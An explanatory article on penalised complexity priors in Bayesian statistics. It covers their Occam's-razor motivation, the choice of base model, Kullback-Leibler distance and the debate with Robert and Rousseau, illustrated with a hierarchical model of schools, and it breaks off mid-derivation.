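# Penalised complexity priors: Occam's razor as a prior on distance from a base model

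## Choosing a prior for how flexible a model may be

A penalised complexity prior, or PC prior, is a probability distribution for a number that controls how far one part of a statistical model may depart from its simplest version, called the base model. The density of the prior is highest at the base model and falls at a constant rate as the distance from it grows. Daniel Simpson, Håvard Rue, Thiago Martins, Andrea Riebler and Sigrunn Sørbye proposed the idea in a preprint, *Penalising model component complexity* (2014), as a formal use of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. *Statistical Science* published a revised version under the same title in 2017, with comments by David Dunson, Jim Hodges and James Scott, and a joint comment by Christian Robert and Judith Rousseau. Simpson and his colleagues replied in *You Just Keep on Pushing My Love over the Borderline* (2017),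 where they explain that they had wanted to give people in the wider debate about priors something definite to argue over.

In a Bayesian analysis every unknown quantity has a probability distribution. The prior is its distribution before the data come in. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown. Multiply the two, rescale the result so that the total probability is one, and the outcome is the posterior, the distribution once the data are in. In symbols, with ∝ for "is proportional to":

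$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

With plenty of data, the likelihood is sharply peaked, and most sensible priors lead to nearly the same posterior. Many analysts count on this. In a talk also titled *Penalising model component complexity*, Rue (2014) listed that hope among the field's practical problems with priors and added that hierarchical models make everything harder.

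### Schools that may or may not differ

Suppose that pupils in eight schools sit the same test, with marks from 200 to 800. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of pupil $i$ in school $j$. A simple hierarchical model for the scores has two levels:

$$y_{ij} \sim N(\mu + \alpha_j,\; s^2), \qquad \alpha_j \sim N(0,\; \sigma^2)$$

Here $N(m, v)$ is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The overall average is $\mu$, the spread of pupils within a school is $s$, and $\alpha_j$ is how far school $j$ is above or below the average. Apart from the choice of letters, this is the basic model that Gelman (2006) studied in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*. The deviations $\alpha_j$ form a random effect, which means the model treats these unknowns as draws from one common distribution, with standard deviation σ. Because σ governs the distribution of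 other unknowns, it is a hyperparameter, and like any unknown in a Bayesian model it needs a prior.

If σ is zero, every $\alpha_j$ is zero and all eight schools share one mean. If σ is huge, the average of the other schools says next to nothing about any given one. In between, the model pulls each school's own average part of the way towards $\mu$. For known $\mu$, $s$ and σ, the size of the pull in a school with $n_j$ pupils is a fraction between 0 and 1, which the notes *Hierarchical Bayes* call $B_j$:

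$$B_j = \frac{s^2/n_j}{s^2/n_j + \sigma^2}$$

Take a school with 25 pupils and an average of 540, where $\mu$ is 500 and $s$ is 100.

| σ (points) | Precision τ = 1/σ² | Pull towards the overall average | Estimate for the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 500 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 94% | 502.4 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 50% | 520 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 4% | 538.5 |

The pupils and their scores are the same in every row, so only the change in σ affects whether we judge this a good school or an average one with a lucky year. Estimates for smaller schools move further toward the overall average. With four pupils instead of 25, a σ of 20 points brings the estimate down to about 505.5. Statisticians call this sharing of information between groups "borrowing strength", a phrase that *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) applies to this kind of model.

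The table also lists the precision, τ, which is one divided by the variance. Much Bayesian software uses precision instead of the standard deviation, so "no differences between schools" corresponds to an infinite value. Precision is hard to think about, and few teachers could say whether 0.04 or 0.0025 is more plausible for their district.

Ten thousand pupils give a precise value for $s$ but much less information about σ, because σ describes how much the schools vary and there are only eight schools. Gelman showed how much the posterior for σ then depends on the prior, using results from coaching programmes for the Scholastic Aptitude Test in eight schools. (In those data $\alpha_j$ concerns the effect of coaching in a school, whereas in the running example it concerns the school's average score.) A flat prior on σ gave a posterior mostly below 20 points. Gelman then tried an inverse-gamma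 prior on σ² with both parameters set to 1. This family has long been popular because it simplifies the computation. The prior concentrates σ between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior looked much like the prior. As a result, the estimates for the schools moved closer together.

With only the first three schools, the flat prior failed in the other direction, giving σ a posterior with a very long tail of unreasonably high values. Gelman judged that σ could not realistically exceed about 100 points on this test. He also tried a half-Cauchy prior, which is high near zero and falls away slowly. With its scale set to 25 points, this prior removed much of the tail.

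### Overfitting and the razor

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the sample that won't recur. In the school example, this happens when σ is larger than the true spread between schools. The model then bases each school's estimate almost entirely on that school's own average, and predicts next year's scores poorly. The University of Toronto's course notes *Hierarchical models* give the extreme case, in which the estimate for a group of two is based on those two members alone. If σ is too small, the model underfits, pulling the schools' estimates so close to the overall average that real differences between them are lost.

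A single random effect is easy to monitor. Simpson and his co-authors were worried about models with many parts, and often more unknowns than observations. In such a model, they write, the priors control the balance between predictive power and parsimony. They start from Occam's razor, the principle that "simpler model formulations should be preferred until there is enough support" for something more complex. For the schools, the analyst would initially lean towards σ = 0 and give that up as the scores show real differences. This is one of several formal readings of the razor, and it is a mild one, because the prior makes a large σ initially less probable than a small one but never rules it out.

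Dunson warned in his comment that underfitting is no better than overfitting. Simpson and colleagues accepted this in their reply: "we do not want Occam's razor to slit our throat". A prior that keeps σ near zero regardless of the scores would be as bad as one that leaves it unconstrained.

### The choices open to the makers of R-INLA

The proposal came out of a software problem. Rue and several co-authors develop R-INLA, a package for the statistical language R that computes approximate posteriors for a large class of hierarchical models. Its users build a model by adding up components. Rue's talk wrote the general form as

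$$\eta = X\beta + f_1(\ldots;\theta_1) + f_2(\ldots;\theta_2) + \cdots$$

where η is the quantity that the model predicts (perhaps after a transformation), $X\beta$ is an ordinary regression on measured variables, and each $f$ is a further model component. One might be the school effect, another a smooth curve in the pupil's age, a third a map of regional differences. Each comes with its own hyperparameters θ, and every one of those needs a prior.

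Simpson and colleagues write that the developers had two unattractive options. The first was to make every user specify a joint prior for all the parameters, which they concede is arguably correct, but most users would not know how. In the talk, Rue made fun of the standard advice with a slide on which an imaginary user asks three times how to choose a prior and is told each time to express their uncertainty as a probability density. The second option was to ship default priors, but the defaults at the time had little justification. In the preprint, Simpson and colleagues admit that the developers had picked them "partly out of the blue", and in the published version they write that Rue had chosen what seemed sensible to him.

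Statisticians had other methods to offer, and the authors went through them.

An expert prior comes from interviewing people who know the subject and turning their answers into a distribution. Few people object to this when detailed knowledge exists, for instance from earlier stages of the same experiment. Hyperparameters are harder. A head teacher may have a fair idea of the average score but no opinion about the precision of a random effect or the correlation between two random effects. Simpson and colleagues quote Martyn Plummer, who wrote the Bayesian program JAGS, as saying that "nobody can express an informative prior in terms of the precision". A model with six components requires many such judgements.

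Objective priors are meant to add as little information as possible to the data. The best known are the Jeffreys prior, which a formula derives from the likelihood so that the result does not depend on the parameter's scale, and its extension, the reference prior. These priors give answers very close to those of maximum likelihood in well-behaved models, but they work less well in hierarchical ones. Gelman gives an example from the school model, where a flat prior on the logarithm of σ, a seemingly natural way to express ignorance about a positive number, produces a posterior that is not a probability distribution. This prior puts infinite mass near σ = 0, and no data set can exclude that value because chance alone could always have produced the differences between schools.

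Simpson and colleagues raise two further objections to reference priors for models with many components. The priors are hard to derive, and the analyst must derive them again after adding or removing a component, even though applied statisticians routinely compare several versions of a model. They also depend on the order in which the analyst ranks the parameters. Ten proportions that sum to one can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and the choice affects the posterior. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, were not persuaded by the objection about ordering because they argue that PC priors also require the modeller to rank parameters by relevance and complexity. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reference priors are the only complete framework that exists for specifying priors.

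Weakly informative priors lie between expert and objective ones. Gelman defines them as proper distributions (their total probability is finite) that deliberately contain less information than the analyst has. Examples are a prior for adult height that gives no weight to people five metres tall, and the half-Cauchy prior that worked for the three schools. These priors often do well, but Simpson and colleagues argue that there was no general method for constructing them, and Robert and Rousseau agree. Someone with good judgement has to find a suitable prior for each kind of parameter, and that judgement changes over time. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), records a move from flat priors on σ through the half-Cauchy and others to the half-normal, which has a much thinner tail. A software developer who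 needs priors for dozens of component types cannot easily rely on case-by-case judgements that keep changing.

The most common method is to copy the prior from an earlier paper or a software manual. Simpson and colleagues call this risk averse, because the analyst in effect delegates the decision to another researcher, who may have been solving a different problem. Robert and Rousseau, who criticise much else in the paper, agree that copying a prior does not justify it. Copying usually leads to an independent prior for each hyperparameter, and Simpson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because overfitting is a property of the whole model. Many of the copied priors are also gamma distributions on a precision, which have zero density at the base model on Simpson and colleagues' distance scale.

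A default prior can be strongly informative by accident, even if it looks harmless. R-INLA's reference page still gives a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.00005 as the default for the precision of a plain Gaussian random effect, though some newer components, such as one for disease maps, come with PC priors. With that default and the school scores as they stand, the prior probability that σ exceeds ten points is about one in two million. Dividing all the scores by 100 first raises the probability of the same event to one in two hundred. Only the unit of measurement has changed, and a user who accepts the default will probably not notice the effect on the prior.

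Simpson and colleagues used this survey to list eight properties that a prior should have. For example, it should limit the flexibility of an overly complex model, its user should know what to change when moving to a new problem, and it should control what a parameter does in the model, whatever the parameter's numerical value. Robert and Rousseau found several of these properties too vague to support a theory. Simpson and colleagues call the list personal and claim only that the resulting priors are useful, understandable, conservative and "better than doing nothing at all".

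The construction itself rests on four principles:

1. Occam's razor: the prior density should fall as a component becomes more complex than its base model.
2. Measure of complexity: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the information lost when the base model stands in for the flexible one, supplies the distance between them.
3. Constant-rate penalisation: each further step of a given length away from the base model reduces the density by the same proportion, wherever the step begins.
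4. User-defined scaling: the user sets the strength of the penalty by stating how improbable it is that some interpretable quantity, such as σ in test points, exceeds a chosen limit.

"Penalising Model Component Complexity" states its four principles explicitly, partly so that others can replace one and keep the rest, and it does this itself in places. But all four assume that someone has already chosen the simplest version of the component.

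## Choosing the base model

For a component whose distribution, $\pi(x \mid \xi)$, depends on a flexibility parameter ξ, Simpson and colleagues define the base model as the "simplest" distribution in that family (their quotation marks). By convention it lies at ξ = 0. For the schools, $x$ is the list of deviations $\alpha_j$ and ξ is their standard deviation σ. If the base model lies at an infinite parameter value, as it does for the precision, the reciprocal of that parameter can serve as ξ.

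The definition gives no method for finding the simplest distribution, but Simpson and colleagues offer two rules of thumb. In the preprint, they want to put a "barrier" in front of each component that an analyst adds, and the simplest version of a component is often no component at all. The second rule is to ask which hypothesis about ξ would be sensible to test.

The second rule makes the base model look like a null hypothesis, the default claim in a statistical test, such as "these schools do not differ". Simpson and colleagues accept the likeness, but their aim is to limit flexibility so that the model predicts better, and they advise against using PC priors directly for tests. A PC prior for σ spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the exact value σ = 0 has probability zero both before and after the data come in. The posterior can concentrate near zero, but it cannot assign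 any probability to the schools being identical. With a spike-and-slab prior it can, because that prior puts some probability on σ = 0 itself and spreads the rest over the other values. Simpson and colleagues agree that such priors control overfitting well, but they object that the computation becomes unmanageable as components are added. Twenty components, each either at its base or away from it, already give more than a million combinations to explore.

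### Which parameters control flexibility

Many parameters have no simplest value. Simpson's blog post *Priors part 4* (2022) gives the mean as an example, because changing it "simply shuttles" the distribution around. If the average mark is 520 instead of 500, the curve of marks slides 20 points to the right and keeps its shape, so neither average is simpler than the other.

Standard deviations are less clear-cut. The school model has two, σ for the spread between schools and $s$ for the spread of pupils within a school. Both belong to Gaussian distributions and could in principle be zero. If σ = 0, all the schools have the same mean, which might well be true of a real district. If $s$ = 0, every pupil in a school gets the same mark, which nobody would believe. Simpson adds that an estimate of $s$ close to zero would suggest a mistake elsewhere in the model, such as having as many groups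 as observations. Simpson calls the idea of a flexibility parameter "deeply contextual", and here σ is one and $s$ usually isn't, although both enter the Gaussian formula in the same way.

The analyst therefore has to choose priors for $\mu$ and $s$ another way. In their examples, Simpson and colleagues often put a flat prior on the overall average and use the PC construction only for parameters like $\sigma$.

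### Four standard cases

| Component | Flexibility parameter | Base value | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School effect | standard deviation σ | 0 | all schools have the same mean |
| Smoothing spline (a flexible curve) | smoothing parameter | infinite | a straight line |
| Student-t errors | degrees of freedom ν | infinite | Gaussian errors |
| Negative binomial counts | overdispersion $a$ | 0 | Poisson counts |

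A smoothing spline fits a curve to the data while penalising bending, and the smoothing parameter sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is infinite, the curve cannot bend at all. Depending on how the spline measures bending, the resulting curve may be a straight line or a constant, and in an example in Simpson's post it is zero everywhere.

Simpson and colleagues used the straight-line base in a study of deaths from larynx cancer among men in 544 German districts between 1986 and 1990. Their model included a spline in each district's lung cancer mortality, a proxy for smoking. Their curve was much straighter than those in an earlier analysis by Natário and Knorr-Held, and they suspect that the earlier priors caused overfitting. A prior that favours a line will straighten a curve somewhat whatever its true shape, so this comparison alone can't show that the earlier curves were overfitted.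 They also cite separate work by two of them in which a linear effect was appropriate.

The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so a model with Student-t errors gives extreme marks a higher probability. The tails get thinner as ν grows, and in the limit the distribution is Gaussian. In the textbook form, ν also changes the spread. With the scale parameter held at 1, the variance is ν/(ν − 2), which is 3 when ν is 3 and 1.25 when ν is 10. For ν above 2, Simpson rewrites the distribution so that its standard deviation stays the same as ν changes, and ν affects only the shape.

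Counts, such as the number of days a pupil misses school, raise a similar problem. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts often vary more. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a variance of $m(1 + am)$, where $m$ is the mean. For a mean of four days and $a$ = 0.5, the variance is 12 instead of 4. Few people would dispute that $a$ = 0, the Poisson case, is the base. But Simpson and colleagues could not separate $a$ from the mean in this form of the distribution, so they needed a typical value of $m$ to compute a prior. They suggested that the ratio of variance to mean might be a better parameter.

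Simpson later found another solution. The same negative binomial distribution arises if each pupil's count is Poisson, with a mean equal to $m$ times a random factor that has mean 1 and variance $a$. One can treat this factor as the model component and penalise its spread, so the penalty no longer depends on $m$.

### A correlation with two possible bases

Suppose now that the schools sit the test every year. Write $x_t$ for one school's deviation from the average in year $t$, and let it follow a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before:

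$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + w_t$$

The $w_t$ are independent Gaussian noise terms, one for each year. If the overall variance of $x_t$ stays fixed, ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next. At ρ = 0, last year's deviation does not help predict this year's. At ρ = 1 there is no noise left, and a school ten points above average stays there permanently.

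Either of these could count as the simplest version, and Simpson and colleagues let the choice depend on the application. Looking for the component's absence doesn't settle it, because a school effect remains in both cases. Looking for a sensible null hypothesis doesn't settle it either, since statisticians routinely test for zero autocorrelation and economists for ρ = 1.

Sørbye and Rue (2016), in *Penalised complexity priors for stationary autoregressive processes*, worked out the priors for both bases. Apart from constant factors, the distances from the two bases are:

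$$d_0(\rho) = \sqrt{-\ln(1-\rho^2)}, \qquad d_1(\rho) = \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Distance from independence, $d_0$, is the same for positive and negative correlations and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1 or −1. Distance from constancy, $d_1$, is greatest at ρ = −1, where a school above average one year would be equally far below it the next. Sørbye and Rue plotted the two priors with a penalty rate of 2 on these scales. At that rate, their formulas give the following prior probabilities.

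| Event | Base ρ = 0 | Base ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ is negative | 50% | 8% |
| ρ is between −0.1 and 0.1 | 18% | 3% |
| ρ is above 0.5 | 17% | 80% |
| ρ is above 0.9 | 4% | 50% |

The two distances have different scales, so equal rates do not give equally strong penalties here. But no choice of rates would make the priors agree. The prior with base ρ = 0 is symmetric around zero, so the probability that ρ exceeds 0.5 is always less than one half, whereas with base ρ = 1 it is always more than one half.

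There is a good argument that only ρ = 1 is a natural base model. Over ten years, the component contains ten deviations for each school. At ρ = 1 these reduce to a single number, so the component is simpler and less able to overfit. At ρ = 0 all ten can vary separately, which lets the model fit random variation in each year's results.

This argument seems convincing for the schools, where most people would expect a good school to stay good. It is weaker when the autoregressive process describes the errors around a trend. An analyst who had never thought about autocorrelation would assume those errors were independent, and in that sense ρ = 0 is the simpler model. Sørbye and Rue also start from independence when they extend the prior to processes that depend on several earlier values. The base for a process that depends on three earlier values is the process that depends on two, and so on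 down to independence. They considered using independence as the base at every stage but thought it might shrink the estimates too much. The ρ = 1 base doesn't fit into this sequence and needs separate treatment.

The choice of base model matters most when the data contain little information. Sørbye and Rue analysed infections in 128 patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that causes repeated infections. Some patients are more prone to infection than their recorded characteristics can explain, and statisticians call this unexplained proneness frailty. Sørbye and Rue wanted to know whether a patient's frailty changes over time. They took constant frailty (ρ = 1) as the natural base and gave ρ a 75% prior probability of exceeding 0.5. The posterior for ρ was almost the same as the prior. Two earlier analyses had found evidence that frailty changes, but Sørbye and Rue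 concluded that the data could not settle the question. They report that their conclusions held when they changed the scales of the priors. Switching the base to ρ = 0 would have been a much larger change, and with so little information in the data, the posterior would probably have followed that prior instead.

### How arbitrary the choice is

Robert and Rousseau see "huge arbitrariness" in choosing a base model and its extension. They consider the base model a subjective choice and want Simpson and colleagues to acknowledge this. The autocorrelation example supports them, and Simpson and colleagues hardly deny the point, since they count knowledge of the base model among the information that the user supplies and endorse the statistician David Draper's call for "transparent subjectivity". The objection therefore holds, but it applies mostly to anyone who presents a PC prior as neutral.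 It is stronger for software defaults, because a user can inherit a base model without knowing that anyone chose it.

Robert and Rousseau also doubt that anyone could automate the choice. They repeat the point in *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), where they liken the base to the operational model, the one an analyst works with. Simpson and colleagues concede that they still have to work out the priors case by case. This is less of a problem for a package like R-INLA, because its developers can decide once that the base for a plain random effect is σ = 0, and that will suit nearly everyone who uses the component. They can't do the same for ρ. Even a choice that looks obvious can be wrong, as Simpson and colleagues found in regressions where only a few of many variables matter.

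A standard deviation of zero and an infinite precision describe the same distribution, and the prior is the same whichever the analyst uses. Robert and Rousseau argue that analysts typically define a base under a given parameterisation, so the whole approach depends on how they write the model. This objection is only partly right, and it is mistaken if it concerns only the label on the parameter.

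But a parameterisation also determines what stays fixed while the flexibility parameter moves, and this can change the base itself. In the autoregressive process, the variance of $x_t$ equals the noise variance divided by 1 − ρ². If the analyst fixes the noise variance at 1 instead of fixing the variance of $x_t$, the variance of $x_t$ is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1, which described a school that never changes when the variance of $x_t$ was fixed, the school's deviation now drifts without limit. The textbook Student-t distribution has a milder version of the problem, because a step away from the Gaussian changes the spread as well as the tails. In this form the objection still holds, and the remedy is to choose parameters that each control one thing, as Simpson did for the Student-t.

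Robert and Rousseau also question the comparison with a null hypothesis, and wonder whether every base model translates into one. This doubt is fair, since the comparison doesn't determine the base model for ρ. They also think that a series of nested models should lead naturally to a method for testing many hypotheses at once. That proposes a different use of the models, and doesn't count against using a base model to improve predictions.

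Robert and Rousseau complain that the base model is a conceptual notion and not a mathematical one, and nobody has yet defined "simplest" mathematically. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters*, a 2019 paper that builds on PC priors, allows the base to be simpler, sparser or just "more intuitive". Simpson and colleagues themselves use "simplest" in more than one sense. For a school effect, the simplest version is no effect. In their model of heart attacks among 462 South African men, the base divides the explained variation equally among age, blood pressure and cholesterol, although a base that attributed all of it to one factor would have fewer components. They argue that without further knowledge it makes sense to treat the three alike.

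Complexity in a PC prior always means distance from a base that someone has picked. If the base is ρ = 1, a school that never changes is the simplest model, and independence from year to year counts as complicated. Choosing ρ = 0 as the base reverses this. Robert and Rousseau are "definitely supportive" of putting a prior on the distance from the base once there is one.

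## Measuring the distance from the base model

PC priors measure how far a component is from its base by comparing their probability distributions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD). Subtracting the parameter values would be simplest, and for the schools would give σ − 0. In *Priors part 4*, Simpson argues against this because subtraction fails when the base value is infinite, as it is for a precision, and because it ignores what the parameter does in the model.

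### Information lost

Write $f$ for the density of the flexible model and $g$ for the density of the base. The KLD is

$$\mathrm{KLD}(f\,\|\,g) = \int f(x)\,\ln\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx$$

At each value of $x$, the logarithm compares the densities under the two models. The integral averages these logarithms over the values that the flexible model produces. This average, which Simpson and colleagues call the information lost, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, describe it more precisely as the expected amount of information, in natural units called nits, needed to recover $f$ from $g$.

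A test that pupils either pass or fail gives a small example, with a sum in place of the integral. Suppose a pupil passes with probability 0.8 under $f$ and 0.5 under $g$. Then

$$\mathrm{KLD}(f\,\|\,g) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives 0.223, so the order matters. If $g$ made a pass certain, the second term would divide by zero and KLD(f‖g) would be infinite, because a fail would be possible under the flexible model but impossible under the base model. The divergence is infinite for the school effect for the same reason.

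### Why the authors take a square root

Take two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by μ (here just the gap between two means). If the base has mean 0, the logarithm of the density ratio at $x$ is $\mu x - \mu^2/2$. Under the flexible model $x$ averages μ, so the KLD is $\mu^2/2$. Doubling the gap quadruples the KLD, which makes it a poor ruler. Simpson and colleagues therefore define the distance as

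$$d(f\,\|\,g) = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KLD}(f\,\|\,g)}$$

which in this example is simply |μ|. The factor 2 is there for convenience.

Many other models behave the same way close to the base. For a small flexibility parameter ξ, the KLD is about $\tfrac12 I(0)\,\xi^2$, so $d$ is roughly proportional to ξ. Here $I(0)$ is the Fisher information at the base, which measures how strongly the distribution changes when the parameter changes slightly. *Priors part 4* also shows that the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two models, is at most $d/2$. At a distance of 0.1, the two probabilities of any event therefore differ by at most five percentage points.

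Simpson warns that the KLD without the square root would rise too sharply and might penalise flexible models too much. An exponential prior on $\mu^2/2$ would also give |μ| a density of zero at the base model, μ = 0, which the prior should favour.

Because $d$ compares distributions, relabelling the parameter doesn't change it. A standard deviation of 20 points, a variance of 400 and a precision of 0.0025 all describe the same spread of schools, so they are equally far from any given base. The difference between two parameter values does depend on the scale, since going from σ = 10 to σ = 20 changes the standard deviation by 10, the variance by 300 and the precision by 0.0075. Robert and Rousseau list this invariance as one of the idea's attractions. The KLD also stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of $x$, such as recording marks in hundreds of points, because both densities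 change by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

### An infinite distance for the school effect

The base model for the school effect puts all its probability on a single value, zero, and so has no density to put into the formula. Simpson and colleagues approach it through a Gaussian with a very small standard deviation ε. For the deviation of one school, the logarithm of the density ratio is

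$$\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \frac{x^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Under the flexible model the average of $x^2$ is σ², which gives

$$\mathrm{KLD}\big(N(0,\sigma^2)\,\|\,N(0,\varepsilon^2)\big) = \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

(*Priors part 4* prints this formula with a wrong sign and a missing factor of one half, but neither error affects the prior.) As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, and $d$ is close to σ/ε. At ε = 0 the distance is infinite for every positive σ, because the flexible model allows schools to differ and the base model does not.

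The way out is to notice that 1/ε multiplies every distance equally. For any tiny ε, a σ of 20 points is twice as far from the base as a σ of 10. An exponential prior on σ/ε with a given rate is also the same thing as an exponential prior on σ with that rate divided by ε. Simpson and colleagues hold this second rate fixed while ε goes to zero. The factor 1/ε has then moved into the rate, and the distance becomes

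$$d(\sigma) = \sigma$$

The number of schools drops out in the same way. Eight independent deviations have eight times the KLD of one, which multiplies $d$ by √8, a constant factor that can be absorbed into the rate.

The ratio σ/ε has no unit, but the new distance is in test points. Dividing all the marks by 100 therefore divides the distance by 100, and the user has to adjust the rate to match. The link with information also weakens, because the user can no longer tell how many nits the base model loses at σ = 20, only that σ = 20 is twice as far away as σ = 10.

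Bolin, Simas and Xiong (2023), in *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors*, argue that users of PC priors tend to overlook this problem. They treat the rescaling as an unofficial fifth principle, needed whenever the KLD to the base is infinite. The autoregressive process needs it if the base is ρ = 1, and so do some splines. It is unnecessary if the base is independence (ρ = 0), or for Student-t errors with ν above 2 and a Gaussian base, because the KLD is then finite. Bolin and colleagues prove that the rescaled distance is unique up to a constant, however one separates the infinite factor from the rest. But they find it hard to interpret in terms of the KLD, and they point out that a different repair could give a different prior. For the school effect, this objection is mostly about how to interpret the distance, because the user sets the rate by thinking about σ in test points and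 doesn't need to know how many nits correspond to a point.

### The direction of the comparison

Robert and Rousseau ask why the KLD should run from the flexible model to the base and not the other way. In the other direction, the formula for the school effect becomes

$$\mathrm{KLD}\big(N(0,\varepsilon^2)\,\|\,N(0,\sigma^2)\big) = \frac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

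For small ε this is about $\ln(\sigma/\varepsilon) - \tfrac12$. The two distances behave very differently, as the values for ε = 0.01 show.

| σ (points) | Forward distance (flexible to base) | Reverse distance (base to flexible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.58 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.17 |

The forward distance reflects the loss from treating schools as identical when they differ. If σ is 1, a typical school is about a hundred base-model standard deviations from zero, where the base model has almost no density. The reverse distance reflects the loss from allowing for differences that do not exist, which is mild because the flexible model only wastes some probability on values that never occur. Doubling σ adds about 0.69 nats to the reverse KLD, whatever the starting value of σ.

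Both distances become infinite as ε goes to zero, but only the forward one can be rescaled to give a prior for σ. The reverse KLD contains ε in the term $\ln\sigma - \ln\varepsilon$, so ε can't be factored out and absorbed into the rate. The reverse distance at σ = 2 is 8% greater than at σ = 1 when ε is 0.01, and only 2% greater when ε is $10^{-8}$. If the reverse distance is rescaled to stay finite in the limit, every positive σ is equally far from the base, so no prior for σ follows. This is what Robert and Rousseau mean when they say that the reverse choice would leave the PC prior undefined.

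Stopping short of the limit doesn't help much. With ε fixed at 0.01, an exponential prior on the reverse distance that gives σ a median of 1 point still puts 36% probability on σ above 100 points. Gelman thought values that large unrealistic for the coaching data.

Robert and Rousseau accept that the forward direction works here. They ask whether there is a reason for it "more illuminating than the mere observation" that one direction works in the Gaussian case and the other fails. They don't find it obvious that either direction gives a better notion of complexity.

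In the preprint, Simpson and colleagues argue that the measure of complexity must be asymmetric because "Occam's razor is naturally non-symmetric". *Priors part 4* compares the base model to a point at the bottom of a valley and a flexible model to the top of a hill, with climbing taking more effort than coming down. Simpson argues that, similarly, data can more easily show that a simple model should be more complex than that a complex model should be simpler, and that the prior should partly even this out. Later users repeat this reasoning. *A semiparametric generalized exponential regression model with a principled distance-based prior* (2023) justifies the forward direction by an interest in the complexity that the more intricate model adds, "rather than the other way around".

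The forward KLD is also the average evidence against the base, as a log likelihood ratio, from one observation generated by the flexible model. In the schools example, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, one school's deviation gives on average about 4,995 nits of evidence against the base if the flexible model is true, but only about 4.1 nits against the flexible model if the base is true. Data give much stronger evidence against a model that is too simple than against one that is too complex, so it makes sense for the prior to guard against excess complexity.

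This is a good reason to favour the base model, but it doesn't determine how to measure distance from it. Both directions of the KLD are asymmetric, so the razor's asymmetry is no reason to prefer one over the other. One could even argue for the reverse direction, because PC priors are meant to prevent overfitting and the reverse KLD measures the loss from using a flexible model when the base is true.

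Nor does the reverse direction always fail. Take the autoregressive process over two years, with independence as the base. The forward distance is the $d_0(\rho)$ of Sørbye and Rue, and the reverse distance is

$$d_{\text{reverse}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} + \ln(1-\rho^2)}$$

At ρ = 0.1 the forward and reverse distances are both about 0.10, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 1.29 and 2.62. Either would give a proper prior, and at equal rates the reverse one would penalise strong correlations more heavily. The failure of the reverse distance for random effects is no guide to choosing between them here, so Robert and Rousseau's question still lacks a general answer. In practice the forward direction has become the convention, and *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* (2026) still uses it.

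The choice of direction matters less close to the base model, provided the base is an ordinary member of its family and not a single point. Both directions then reduce to the same approximation, $\tfrac12 I(0)\,\xi^2$.

### Hidden effects or observed data

The analyst also has to decide which distributions to compare. This is clearest for counts, such as the number of school days that pupils miss. The negative binomial model multiplies the mean $m$ by an unobserved random factor $u$, which has a gamma distribution.

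One option is to measure the distance between the negative binomial and Poisson distributions of the observed counts. This distance depends on both $a$ and the mean $m$, and Simpson found no closed formula for it. For small $a$ it is about $am/\sqrt2$. At $a$ = 0.5, the exact value is 0.29 if pupils miss one day on average and 0.90 if they miss four. When absences are rare, almost every count is 0 or 1 whatever the value of $a$, so the two models are hard to tell apart.

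The other option is to compare the hidden factors. The distance is again infinite, because the base allows only the value 1. Removing the infinite constant leaves

$$d(a) = \sqrt{2\ln(1/a) - 2\psi(1/a)} \approx \sqrt{a}$$

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The mean has disappeared, and the distance is roughly the standard deviation of the hidden factor. Simpson describes the approximation as fine but imperfect. At $a$ = 0.5 the exact distance is 0.74 and the approximation 0.71, while at $a$ = 4 they are 2.38 and 2. Simpson also admits that a prior built against a nearly constant factor isn't legally the same as one built against a constant factor, but calls it "morally the same".

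These two options differ in how the distance depends on $a$ as well as on $m$. If $a$ rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the distance between the hidden factors doubles, but the distance between the counts roughly quadruples when the mean is small. The priors would therefore have different shapes near the Poisson model, and no choice of rate would make them match.

Ripstein, Brown and Stafford (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Disaggregation with Changing Areal Boundaries*, needed such a prior to map deaths of girls under five in Belgium and the Netherlands, where the reporting regions changed twice between 2018 and 2023. They started from the joint distribution of the count and its hidden factor, whose KLD splits into two parts:

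$$\text{KLD} = \underbrace{\text{average KLD between the counts, given } u}_{\text{depends on } m} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{KLD between the distributions of } u}_{\text{does not depend on } m}$$

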